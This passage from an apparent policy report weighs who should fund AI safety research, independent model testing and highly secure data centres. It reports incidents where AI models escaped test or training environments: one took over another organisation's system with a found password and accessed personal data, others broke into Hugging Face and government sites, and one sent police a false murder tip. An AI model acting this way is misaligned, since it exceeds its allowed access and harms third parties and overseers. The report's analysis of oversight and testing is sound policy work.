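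Even so, paying a developer to do profitable safety work sooner could be worthwhile, because a few months may matter a great deal if the next model is dangerous. The commercial value of safety work also changes. Before the summer of 2026, a company might have seen little profit in preventing its models from escaping a test environment, but afterwards it had an obvious reason to pay for that work.

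If developers spend more on safety mainly after visible failures, public money that prevents small failures may also remove their reason to spend. Some of the public money would then replace private money, even though the government never paid the developers anything. The burst of activity after July 2026 supports the claim that developers respond to visible failures, but there is much less evidence that preventing small failures reduces their spending. Letting people come to harm to keep companies alert would also be a strange basis for policy. The argument is a better reason to fund long-term research, which does little to reduce incidents in the near future.

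### Is it enough?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an outside testing organisation, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

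The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

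If limited capability keeps the risk low, the margin will shrink as models improve. According to the Associated Press story, METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive private data, METR again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

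By METR's standard, Anthropic's safety work in July was probably sufficient for the models it had, but it could not have supported much more capable ones. More chips would not necessarily have closed the gap, because METR mainly criticized the monitoring and the quality of the evidence, which depend on skilled people at least as much as on computing power. Anthropic later moved staff to monitoring and alignment, which addresses that weakness more directly than a larger computing share would.

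### Would public money add to private spending or replace it?

Suppose a developer would spend $700 million a year on computing for safety research even without government money, and a government contributes $100 million. The developer can then move $100 million of its own money to training a larger model. Safety researchers still get $700 million, and taxpayers have in effect paid for the larger model. Nobody outside the company would notice without detailed logs.

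The government could instead pay only for spending above $700 million. But if the developer's research computing tripled and safety's share stayed the same, the government would be paying for a rise in safety spending to $2.1 billion that would have happened anyway. A baseline set as a share of computing would grow with the company, but the developer could meet it by relabelling projects as safety work. OpenAI's promise to Superalignment had similar problems because it covered only the computing secured by one date and did not define how to count it. A workable contract would have to specify the chip-hours due each quarter, the work that qualifies and an auditor with access to the logs.

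Price is another obstacle. A developer as short of computing power as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026 loses sales when it moves chips to research, so it would want compensation for the lost profit as well as the cost of the chips. A government could get more research for the same money by renting chips from a cloud company, or building its own cluster as Britain did with Isambard-AI, and granting computing time to researchers outside the developers. Many of these researchers have no large private computing budget that the grant could replace. But they can rarely examine the internals of the most capable models.

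Nobody can yet compare a developer's safety spending before and after a large public contract, so the evidence is indirect. OpenAI accepted a 20% overhead for monitoring without such a contract, which suggests that public money for monitoring would mostly replace OpenAI's own spending. Its treatment of Superalignment suggests that public money for long-term research would add more, provided the contract stopped OpenAI from reassigning the team's chips at the next quarterly review.

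Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a way to avoid paying for years of research that companies would have done anyway in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would wait until AI research was automated enough to pose severe risks, then give developers incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer. Developers could reassign chips quickly but would need enough trained safety researchers to use them. The plan also needs a threshold that outsiders can check. METR's reviewers had unusually good access to Anthropic's data but could say only that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed one.

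## Who builds and pays for independent testing?

Outsiders need evaluation infrastructure to check a developer's claims about its models. This infrastructure has few customers and little resale value, so the earlier reasoning suggests that private firms will be slow to build it. But it needs much less hardware than a training cluster, and several kinds of organisation already run tests.

### What takes longest to prepare

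Chips for independent testing are relatively easy to provide. The Federation of American Scientists' plan for an enlarged CAISI, called CAISI+, would use at most 512 chips, which would fill eight standard racks. With an ordinary building and power supply, they would cost perhaps $35 million to $45 million, out of a set-up cost of at least $155 million.

Guarding the models takes much longer. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see everything a model can do, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. Such a version would be very valuable to a thief. Some tests also use secret data, for example about nuclear weapons design. CAISI+ would therefore have an SL5 facility with no outside connection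 for the most sensitive work, and would borrow ordinary capacity from the Department of Energy's laboratories for the rest. The SL5 facility would take so long to build that planning would have to start immediately.

Specialist staff are also hard to hire quickly. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Testers who handle classified data need security clearances as well.

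Realistic test environments need constant upkeep. An AI agent that fills in forms needs copies of websites to practise on, and those copies can break. In one Anthropic evaluation, a model submitted a real government form because the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

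### Private testers

Developers do much of the testing themselves. They already hold the model weights, so the weights don't have to be transferred, and they can pay market salaries. Published spending figures, such as Anthropic's 6%, combine testing with other safety work, so it is hard to tell how much developers spend on testing alone.

Testers who work for the developer have a conflict of interest, since the company loses revenue if a bad result delays a release. Developers can reply that an accident would cost them more than a delay. This argument is good when customers would notice the harm and blame the model, but weaker when the harm falls on strangers or appears years later. A developer can also let its testers report to independent board members instead of to the managers who want to launch the product.

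Commercial testers sell their services to developers. Scale AI, for example, agreed to design tests with the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. Developers could then have Scale run the tests and choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be costly and slow. Scale had an interest in making this argument, but the estimates for CAISI+ support it.

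A commercial tester that is stricter than its competitors may lose its next contract. It may also have other business in the industry it tests. Scale itself signed the Biden administration's voluntary pledges on AI development in 2023, alongside companies such as Nvidia and IBM, according to ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Commit to White House's Responsible AI Development Efforts* (2023). Scale's agreement partly addresses the first problem, because a tester cannot easily soften a test the government helped write. Another remedy would be for a neutral body to assign auditors, so that developers could not choose a lenient one.

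METR is a non-profit that relies on donors, so it loses no fee if it criticises a developer. But it needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and private data. A company that disliked a review could decline to invite METR back, although Anthropic let METR's harsh review of its risk report appear uncut. Donors would find it harder to pay for a centre like CAISI+, which would need tens of millions of dollars a year on top of its set-up cost.

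### The British and American institutes

A public testing body depends on continued political support rather than on fees or gifts. UK AISI has had that support so far. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before release. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the government also set aside £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

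The American body has good access to models but much less money. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and that its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The new agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

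Microsoft tests its own models but says CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gold that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies.

CAISI has weak legal backing and little money. Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither developers nor other agencies have a legal duty to act on its findings. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. It also has a $10 million loan from a federal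 technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million. Setting up CAISI+ alone would cost more than ten times its 2026 funding.

The administration has also changed its mind about CAISI several times. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. A week after the May agreements, the Commerce Department took its announcement of them off its website without explanation (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer.

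Officials have even changed which part of CAISI's work they emphasize. In January Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should focus on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In July, a day after OpenAI disclosed that its model had hacked Hugging Face, he said CAISI could use more resources and stressed its testing of models. A company that built a laboratory hoping to sell tests to CAISI would have had to guess which emphasis would last.

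UK AISI seems to have more influence on developers than CAISI does. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several 2026 models listed multiple vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI's findings may have been secret, so this does not prove that its tests were worse.

Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which mainly exists to promote economic growth and could therefore be reluctant to publicise faults in American products. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to another department for this reason. Governments can also receive support from developers. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, while the government is investing £100 million. The lab will look for biological threats, so the credits are not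 a direct conflict, but similar gifts would be one if UK AISI came to depend on them, because it tests these companies' models.

### The NSA's secret tests

The US government has given the National Security Agency (NSA), its code-breaking and electronic intelligence agency, a leading role in testing models' hacking abilities. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to need special attention, with the help of classified tests. Developers can then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing and provides no new money. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the system the order creates as significant, even though it is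 voluntary.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was negotiating for access to "all the models" but did not confirm that any developer had provided an unreleased one (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). The White House had already excluded models whose weights anyone can download. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that by December the NSA was examining unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowing them down. The administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

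VandeHei says the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models (attack them to find their weaknesses). If that is right, the United States already has part of the capacity that a long-term contract might buy. The NSA has secure buildings and cleared specialists for its intelligence work, and can use some of them to test AI.

This capacity covers only part of the testing needed. The June order concerns hacking, and a model that is safe in that respect may still deceive its users or help someone make a biological weapon. Outside researchers cannot check secret results, and customers cannot learn from them. The NSA also wants to use the models, so it may be reluctant to delay one it finds useful. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic is, may not want to give an unreleased model to the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

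### When test environments failed

Several test environments failed in 2026 because the models inside could reach outside systems. Anthropic's prospectus describes cybersecurity tests it ran with an outside partner. The test environment was supposed to have no web access, but an error left it connected to the internet, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. While pursuing an impossible task, one of them found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and accessed someone's personal data.

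Anthropic found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and some of its riskier training environments. The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause some training. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that one of OpenAI's models also broke into an Australian government website during training. Training environments therefore need the same isolation as test environments.

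In October Anthropic extended a ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations, after finding more cases of models using real websites, including some run by US government agencies, in ways it did not intend. On 18 July, for example, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The police system marked it as spam, but Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

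The clearest cause of the error in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests was carelessness, not a lack of money. The company was spending billions of dollars on research, and it costs almost nothing to check that a machine cannot reach the internet. The long sessions suggest that nobody was watching closely, or that the people watching did not realise the systems were real. Anthropic blamed poor operational security for the cases it reported in July. Haste may also have contributed, since developers are under pressure to release models quickly, but there is no direct evidence of it.

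Steady public funding does not guarantee careful testing, as UK AISI's July incident with an open internet connection shows. A government that paid for more testing without specifying who checks that the test environment is isolated and who monitors each run might get more accidents.

Money would help more with making tests realistic. Anthropic's models can no longer use the live internet in internal evaluations, so the company needs convincing copies of websites to learn how an agent would behave online. Other testers need similar copies, but a company that built and maintained them for everyone would bear the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. A shared collection of isolated websites and networks would therefore be a good use of a public contract.

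### Auditors by New Year's Eve

A government can also create customers for testers without buying any tests. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check that the monitoring works, hire independent auditors or evaluators, and have independent board members oversee the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no common method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

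On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Nobody can build a test laboratory in four weeks, so the first auditors will have to use existing staff and facilities. They may not need a laboratory at first, because their job is to check whether a company's controls work, and they can do much of that on the company's premises.

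Whether auditors will invest in facilities depends on how long they expect developers to keep their promise of independent testing. The voluntary pledges that AI companies made in 2023 included testing by independent experts before release. After the 2024 presidential election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep those pledges, and only some said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The companies had made progress on some pledges, including testing, but it was unclear whether the pledges were the reason.

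Suppose an auditor spends $120 million on an isolated laboratory and wants to recover the cost over five years. Ignoring running costs and profit, it needs $24 million a year, or $4 million from each of the six companies. If three of them leave after two years, the auditor still has $72 million to recover, and the remaining three must pay $8 million a year each, which gives them a reason to leave too. An auditor that fears this will hire people, whom it can move to other work, instead of building a laboratory.

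The companies could easily afford to solve this problem themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $4 million about every half hour. If all six companies signed five-year take-or-pay contracts, the auditor could borrow against them, just as cloud companies borrow against Anthropic's promises to pay for computing. The contracts would also protect the auditor from hold-up. The government would not have to spend anything, but the accord does not require the companies to commit for that long.

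A law could sustain demand for independent testing longer than a promise could. The draft Great American AI Act would require frontier developers to have an auditor licensed by CAISI, though not to follow the auditor's recommendations. In July, Transformer reported that the draft had little chance of passing in the current Congress, mainly because many Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws.

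Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators working inside the company would increase demand for evaluators more than for new facilities. They could examine unreleased models where Anthropic already keeps them, so nobody would have to copy the weights or build a second secure cluster. But they would depend on the company for access and equipment, and might grow reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. They would be more independent if someone other than Anthropic paid them and they had the right to publish their findings.

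### A permanent national testing body

The Federation of American Scientists has published two proposals for more lasting public capacity. One of them, CAISI+, would remain a government agency. Congress would authorise it for five years, with an independent review after three, and later make its core functions permanent. The federation recommends giving it a dedicated multi-year budget line. In its first six months, CAISI+ could use classified computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories while it planned its own.

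The National AI Laboratory would be a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs under a long-term agreement with a government department. The California Institute of Technology, for example, runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such a centre can pay more than the civil service while remaining independent of commercial interests. The agreement to run the laboratory would in effect be a long-term government contract for AI testing and research.

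The centre would take time to set up. After announcing its plan for a similar cybersecurity centre in April 2013, the government took 17 months to choose an operator. The Commerce Department would also have to show that no existing organisation could meet the need, and commercial testers might argue that they could. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges critics' complaints that existing centres drift beyond their original missions and that agencies renew their contracts without properly considering alternatives.

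| Body or proposal | Annual funding | How secure the funding is |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | About $15 million | No authorising law, and part of the money is a loan |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | A House committee approved the bill in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million for three years | Discussion draft |
| UK AISI | £66 million, plus £120 million in new investment | Long-term commitments from the government |
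| CAISI+ | $67 million to $155 million after set-up | Proposed five-year authorisation |
| National AI Laboratory, small version | A few tens of millions of dollars | Proposed long-term agreement with an outside operator |

The American bills would only authorize spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the $20 million bill, thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million a year. He also argues that it is unhealthy for each administration to set up a new agency, according to MeriTalk. A modest budget fixed in law might help more than a large one that the next administration could cancel, because it would give specialists more reason to join and suppliers more reason to invest.

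Neither a law nor a bigger budget would immediately give testers a safe place to keep the weights of the most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists warns that CAISI+ would need a sufficiently secure cluster to hold those weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, and that lacking one would severely limit its tests. A national testing body would therefore be an obvious early customer for an SL5 data centre, though a small one.

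## Would anyone build a data centre that can resist hostile states without government help?

CAISI+ would need at most 512 chips, and only its most sensitive work would require Security Level 5 (SL5). A developer training its best models at that level would need hundreds of thousands of chips, in a building that costs more than an ordinary data centre and slows down its staff. Ordinary customers would pay nothing extra for the added security, so an SL5 training centre is among the kinds of safety-relevant capacity that companies are least likely to build unprompted.

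### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 a professional looking for an easy target, and Level 3 criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and Level 5 (SL5) should stop their top-priority operations.

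Thiergart and colleagues imagine the SL5 attacker as a team of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything publicly known. The team might spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using access its government had built up over decades. It could tamper with cooling equipment before delivery, work out encryption keys from a chip's radio emissions, or get one of its own people hired.

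In 2025, developers were not planning to defend against hostile states. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind intended only Level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had promised no specific measures for comparable models. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither the developers nor existing data centres could stop a state from stealing model weights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the task force behind the SL5 draft expects that, on the default path, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

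### What has to start years ahead

The SL5 draft takes most of its building rules from ICD 705, the American standard for SCIFs, the guarded rooms where people handle the most sensitive intelligence. Builders have to shield the building against radio leaks and filter the power supply so that nobody can learn anything from the current. Racks that hold the most sensitive weights need a second shield that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion.

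Shielding is hard to add after a building is finished. Recent changes to ICD 705 require it to be part of the walls, ceilings and doors, so many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, will need a complete rebuild, according to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Holland & Knight 2025, reprinted by Mondaq). A company can move out of an office while builders replace the walls, but a training cluster would have to shut down. By the simple rule used earlier, a $44 billion site needs revenue of roughly $18 billion a year, so closing it for six months would lose about $9 billion.

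Chips take even longer to change. An SL5 chip would control access to its own memory, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips, refuse to run unapproved code and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do some of this but depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory. Chip makers do not design commercial products to withstand physical attack. A developer has to ask for the missing features before the maker finalises the design. If it asks too late, it must wait for another generation of chips or replace hardware that makes up about $30 billion of the $44 billion.

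Companies will probably develop some of these security features without public money, because other customers also want to keep their data private on rented machines. Fewer customers have an obvious reason to buy protection against someone who can physically open the server.

Vetting staff is a different kind of problem, because a developer cannot solve it just by spending more. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of trust for employees. Employees at the highest level would fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, name references to be interviewed and undergo new checks every 13 months. Only they could enter the protected area without an escort. But a private employer cannot search all the records that a government can, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. If it is not, developers will need official help through classified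 contracts, shared information or a new law. A public contract might then matter as much for access to government vetting as for the money.

The restrictions also slow research. Nobody could write and run code interactively next to the most sensitive weights, because all code would first need testing and a digital signature. Large data transfers between protected sites would have to go by encrypted drive, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A developer would work under these limits every year, even if someone else had paid for the building.

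### How much would the security itself cost?

Nevo estimates that SL5 would cost tens of billions of dollars, but an ordinary gigawatt site also costs tens of billions, so whether a private company can afford SL5 depends on the extra cost of securing the site.

Building to ICD 705 costs several times as much as building a traditional office, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). Offices are a poor guide to data centres, where much of the budget goes on generators and cooling equipment, not all of which needs shielding. At a typical gigawatt site, everything except the computers costs $14 billion. If security doubled that, the total would rise from $44 billion to $58 billion, or by about a third, before counting special chips or slower work.

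Amazon's plans for government data centres suggest a smaller premium. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, including regions for secret and top secret work. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, less than an ordinary site typically costs. The comparison is rough, because the $50 billion is a ceiling and part of it will pay for less sensitive government work, but it gives little reason to think that classified construction multiplies the price of a data centre.

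### Why a developer might refuse to pay

Nevo argues that a developer suffers only a fraction of the harm from an attack. For example, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the backdoor doesn't affect the developer's profits in peacetime. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a similar point about theft in the final part of its series *Compute in America* (2025). Training a powerful model is enormously expensive, but a thief can run a stolen one with a fairly modest investment and use it against people who never dealt with the developer.

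Suppose extra security costs $3 billion and prevents a theft that would otherwise have a 10% chance of happening. The theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $60 billion. The security prevents an expected loss of $7 billion, but only $1 billion of that would fall on the developer, so the developer will not buy it. A government could get the security built by contributing slightly more than $2 billion.

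Both Nevo and the Institute for Progress add that a developer may fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Anthropic now makes a similar argument. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, used to commit it to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some of its old commitments, including one based on a RAND security level, make sense only if other companies match them. When it revised the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) described SL5 as out of reach for one company acting alone. This argument suits Anthropic because it excuses the company from an expensive promise, but Anthropic had made that promise publicly and had more to lose by taking it back than an outside critic would.

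The argument that the market will fail to provide this security may weaken as models improve. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model's value to come increasingly from the research it does inside the company, so a theft would cost the developer more. In the example, the developer would pay for the security without government help once a theft would cost it more than $30 billion. By then it might be too late to start, because the building and chips take years. The developer would also still have little reason to guard against a state that would use a stolen model for spying rather than to compete with it.

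### A government-owned site

Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is "unlikely to happen without US government support" and proposes building one in stages. CAISI and the defence and energy departments would first study whether they could convert existing sites, what a new one would need and who would have legal authority over it. One of the two departments would then fund small pilots that run models but don't train them. Government agencies could use the pilots for sensitive work, and a developer that discovered after training that its model was dangerous could move it to one of them in an emergency.

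The government would own the full-scale centres, and public-private partnerships would run them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories. This would remove the risk that a private builder ends up with a stranded asset. But a developer that had moved its weights and researchers into a government building would find it hard to leave if the government raised the rent or changed the rules.

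Public ownership would not make a data centre secure either. Foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* by the think tank IAPS, which consulted 21 security experts. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter to test them, using break-ins and secret software flaws that commercial testers cannot match. Few private companies could arrange such a test, however much they spent.

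Progress has been slow. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, which had published Nevo's essay, was still recommending that government bodies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

### Permits in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress has also proposed Special Compute Zones, in which the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least five gigawatts. In return, developers and computing companies would commit to strong security. The government would not have to buy any computing power.

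The offer is attractive because developers need power quickly, even though electricity is a small part of their costs. The institute estimated that a data centre costs about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. It put electricity at only around $560 a year, about 5% as much, but the chips generate no revenue without it. A new transmission line takes ten years on average, and the largest maker of gas turbines had reportedly sold its output beyond 2030.

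Suppose the government offers to get a developer power a year earlier if it secures its site against hostile states. If the security adds $3 billion to the cost of the site and the earlier power is worth $4 billion, the developer should accept. It would not fall behind its competitors by accepting, because those that refuse would wait longer for power. But a developer that can generate its own electricity, as at Abilene, might value the help at only $1 billion and refuse. The government would also lose its bargaining power if it made permits faster for everyone.

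Enforcement is harder because a developer receives its permit once but pays for guards and restrictions every year, so it will be tempted to cut that spending after the power is on. The government would need inspectors and a penalty large enough to deter this, such as the right to reclaim its financing. In January 2025, President Biden issued an order that attempted a similar exchange using federal land. The institute criticised it for having no full plan to speed up permits, for insisting on clean power, and for setting security requirements too weak to stop a capable state.

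### A data centre for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a more modest SL5 facility, which would run finished models but not train new ones. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically reach the others. Data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, connect some of these parts. A simple diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so a hacker cannot send anything backwards through it.

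Some information still has to move in and out so that people can query the model and get answers. RAND would therefore use formal verification to prove mathematically that the rules for passing data between the parts work as specified. Such a proof covers every case in the specification but not attacks that the specification omits. To make the proofs manageable, RAND would keep the components simple and leave out features that the facility does not need.

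RAND considers the technology proven enough to start building now, whereas Thiergart and colleagues expect chip makers to need years to develop new features. These views are compatible because RAND proposes a much more limited facility. Its software would stay fixed, few people could enter and outside connections would be limited, so researchers who change their code several times a day could not work there.

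RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its summary names no buyer and gives no cost. A large developer could easily afford a small pilot, since eight ordinary racks would match the cluster planned for CAISI+. But governments are the natural customer for most of the uses RAND recommends. RAND paid for the study from its own income and donations, and in August 2026 it was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping, which suggests that nobody had gone much further.

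A secure site for running models protects only the copies inside it. A developer trains the model somewhere else first, and a spy could steal the weights there.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic has given up some speed for security without a government contract. It disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to protect its model weights and other secrets from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company warned that such delays could reduce its revenue and leave it behind competitors.

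On 30 November, Amodei announced that training would start in January instead of November. This is probably the same delay, though the two announcements do not confirm this. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Amodei described the postponement as a precaution rather than a response to an incident, and said Anthropic would extend it if security and safety had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued.

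If the new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20% from its third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, a six-week delay would cost the company about $1.6 billion in revenue. A company that accepts such a loss might also pay a substantial part of the extra cost of a secured building, which weakens the claim that developers will not spend much on security unless rivals do the same.

But Anthropic spent that time mostly on work that a company can do quickly. Mathur reports that it set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and began replacing outside software with its own. Redesigning a chip or rebuilding a data centre takes longer than six weeks. Amodei considers the number of issues typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry, which suggests that developers still had a lot of basic work to do before they came near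 SL5.

The clusters may be the best example of security capacity that a developer has built unprompted. They protect Anthropic's own weights and research secrets, so the company gets much of the benefit. Working under SL5 restrictions would be a bigger sacrifice than a single delay. If the restrictions slowed research by 10%, the company would lose about five weeks every year.

### Were the classified clouds built ahead of contracts?

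Amazon comes closest to building secured capacity at its own risk. It presented the $50 billion programme as its own investment and planned to break ground in 2026. But US intelligence agencies already buy from Amazon under contract, and Amazon calls itself their longest-standing cloud partner. It seems to be building before it has particular orders, but relying on its long relationship with the buyer.

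Amazon is also paying to create some of the demand. In June 2026 it offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until October 2030, for moving work from their own machines to its cloud. The same month, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced that it had set up a cloud environment with Amazon for secret nuclear data, the first authorised for such data across the agency. Amazon also has at least one private customer, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. It was the first to use a new service that lets contractors run their own classified work on Amazon's machines instead of building separate systems, as they did before. However, contractors do most of this work for the government.

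CoreWeave is being more cautious. In July it announced plans with the contractor Leidos to offer its AI cloud inside SCIFs, but they had not yet signed final agreements, and the amount of computing would depend on "mission requirements and federal appropriation priorities" (Leidos, 2026). CoreWeave therefore intends to build once the government has money for it. Constantin (2026) explains in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the obstacle is security clearance, not a shortage of chips. Federal work would also make CoreWeave less dependent on a few very large customers.

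Private companies will evidently invest in highly secured computing when they expect the government to be a large, long-term customer. Amazon, for example, did not need a contract for every building. SL5 training centres have no comparable record of purchases. Their main users would be frontier developers, and neither Amazon nor CoreWeave presented its classified cloud as a place for developers to train models.

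### Is a classified cloud secure enough?

SL5 requires more of a data centre than permission to hold secrets. Thiergart and colleagues start with ICD 705 and Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for clouds with secret data, and add measures such as the special chips, the limit on how fast weights can leave and screening of training data for hidden attacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centres for training frontier models as a distinct class because they concentrate so much value in one place, including weights, algorithms and training data.

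A classified cloud may still have some advantages over a private SL5 site. Its staff can have government clearances, whereas a developer would have to rely on its own imitation of them. Under the SL5 draft, the company's own security chief would also decide whether the building met the standard. The government makes that decision for a SCIF, and it has less reason to overlook a fault when fixing it would delay a product.

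But a classified cloud, like RAND's facility, protects only the copies of a model inside it, so the developer would still have to secure every other copy.

### Building to an unfinished standard

A company that wanted to build an SL5 centre in 2026 would have had to guess at the final requirements. The SL5 draft was version 0.1 and stated that new evidence might change it. The official guidance was less advanced. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, analyses threats and gaps but offers only basic recommendations. NIST accepted comments on it until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note by the law firm Wiley, suggests that the result may influence what federal agencies require of their suppliers.

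Even the older rules for SCIFs keep changing. The government has pressed private companies to modernise their SCIFs quickly. But in May 2026 it withdrew a planning requirement that many contractors had used to decide when and where to invest, according to Cushman & Wakefield, a property firm. They still have to meet the changing security standards. A company facing such changes has good reason to wait before building.

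A long-term contract could specify which version of the standard a building must meet, so the builder knows what it is promising. But attackers would keep improving, and a fixed standard might be out of date before the contract ended. The contract would therefore also have to specify who pays for upgrades. Otherwise, after ten years, the government might have paid for a building that meets every requirement but can no longer keep out the attackers it was meant to stop.

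## Can a government be relied on as a long-term buyer?

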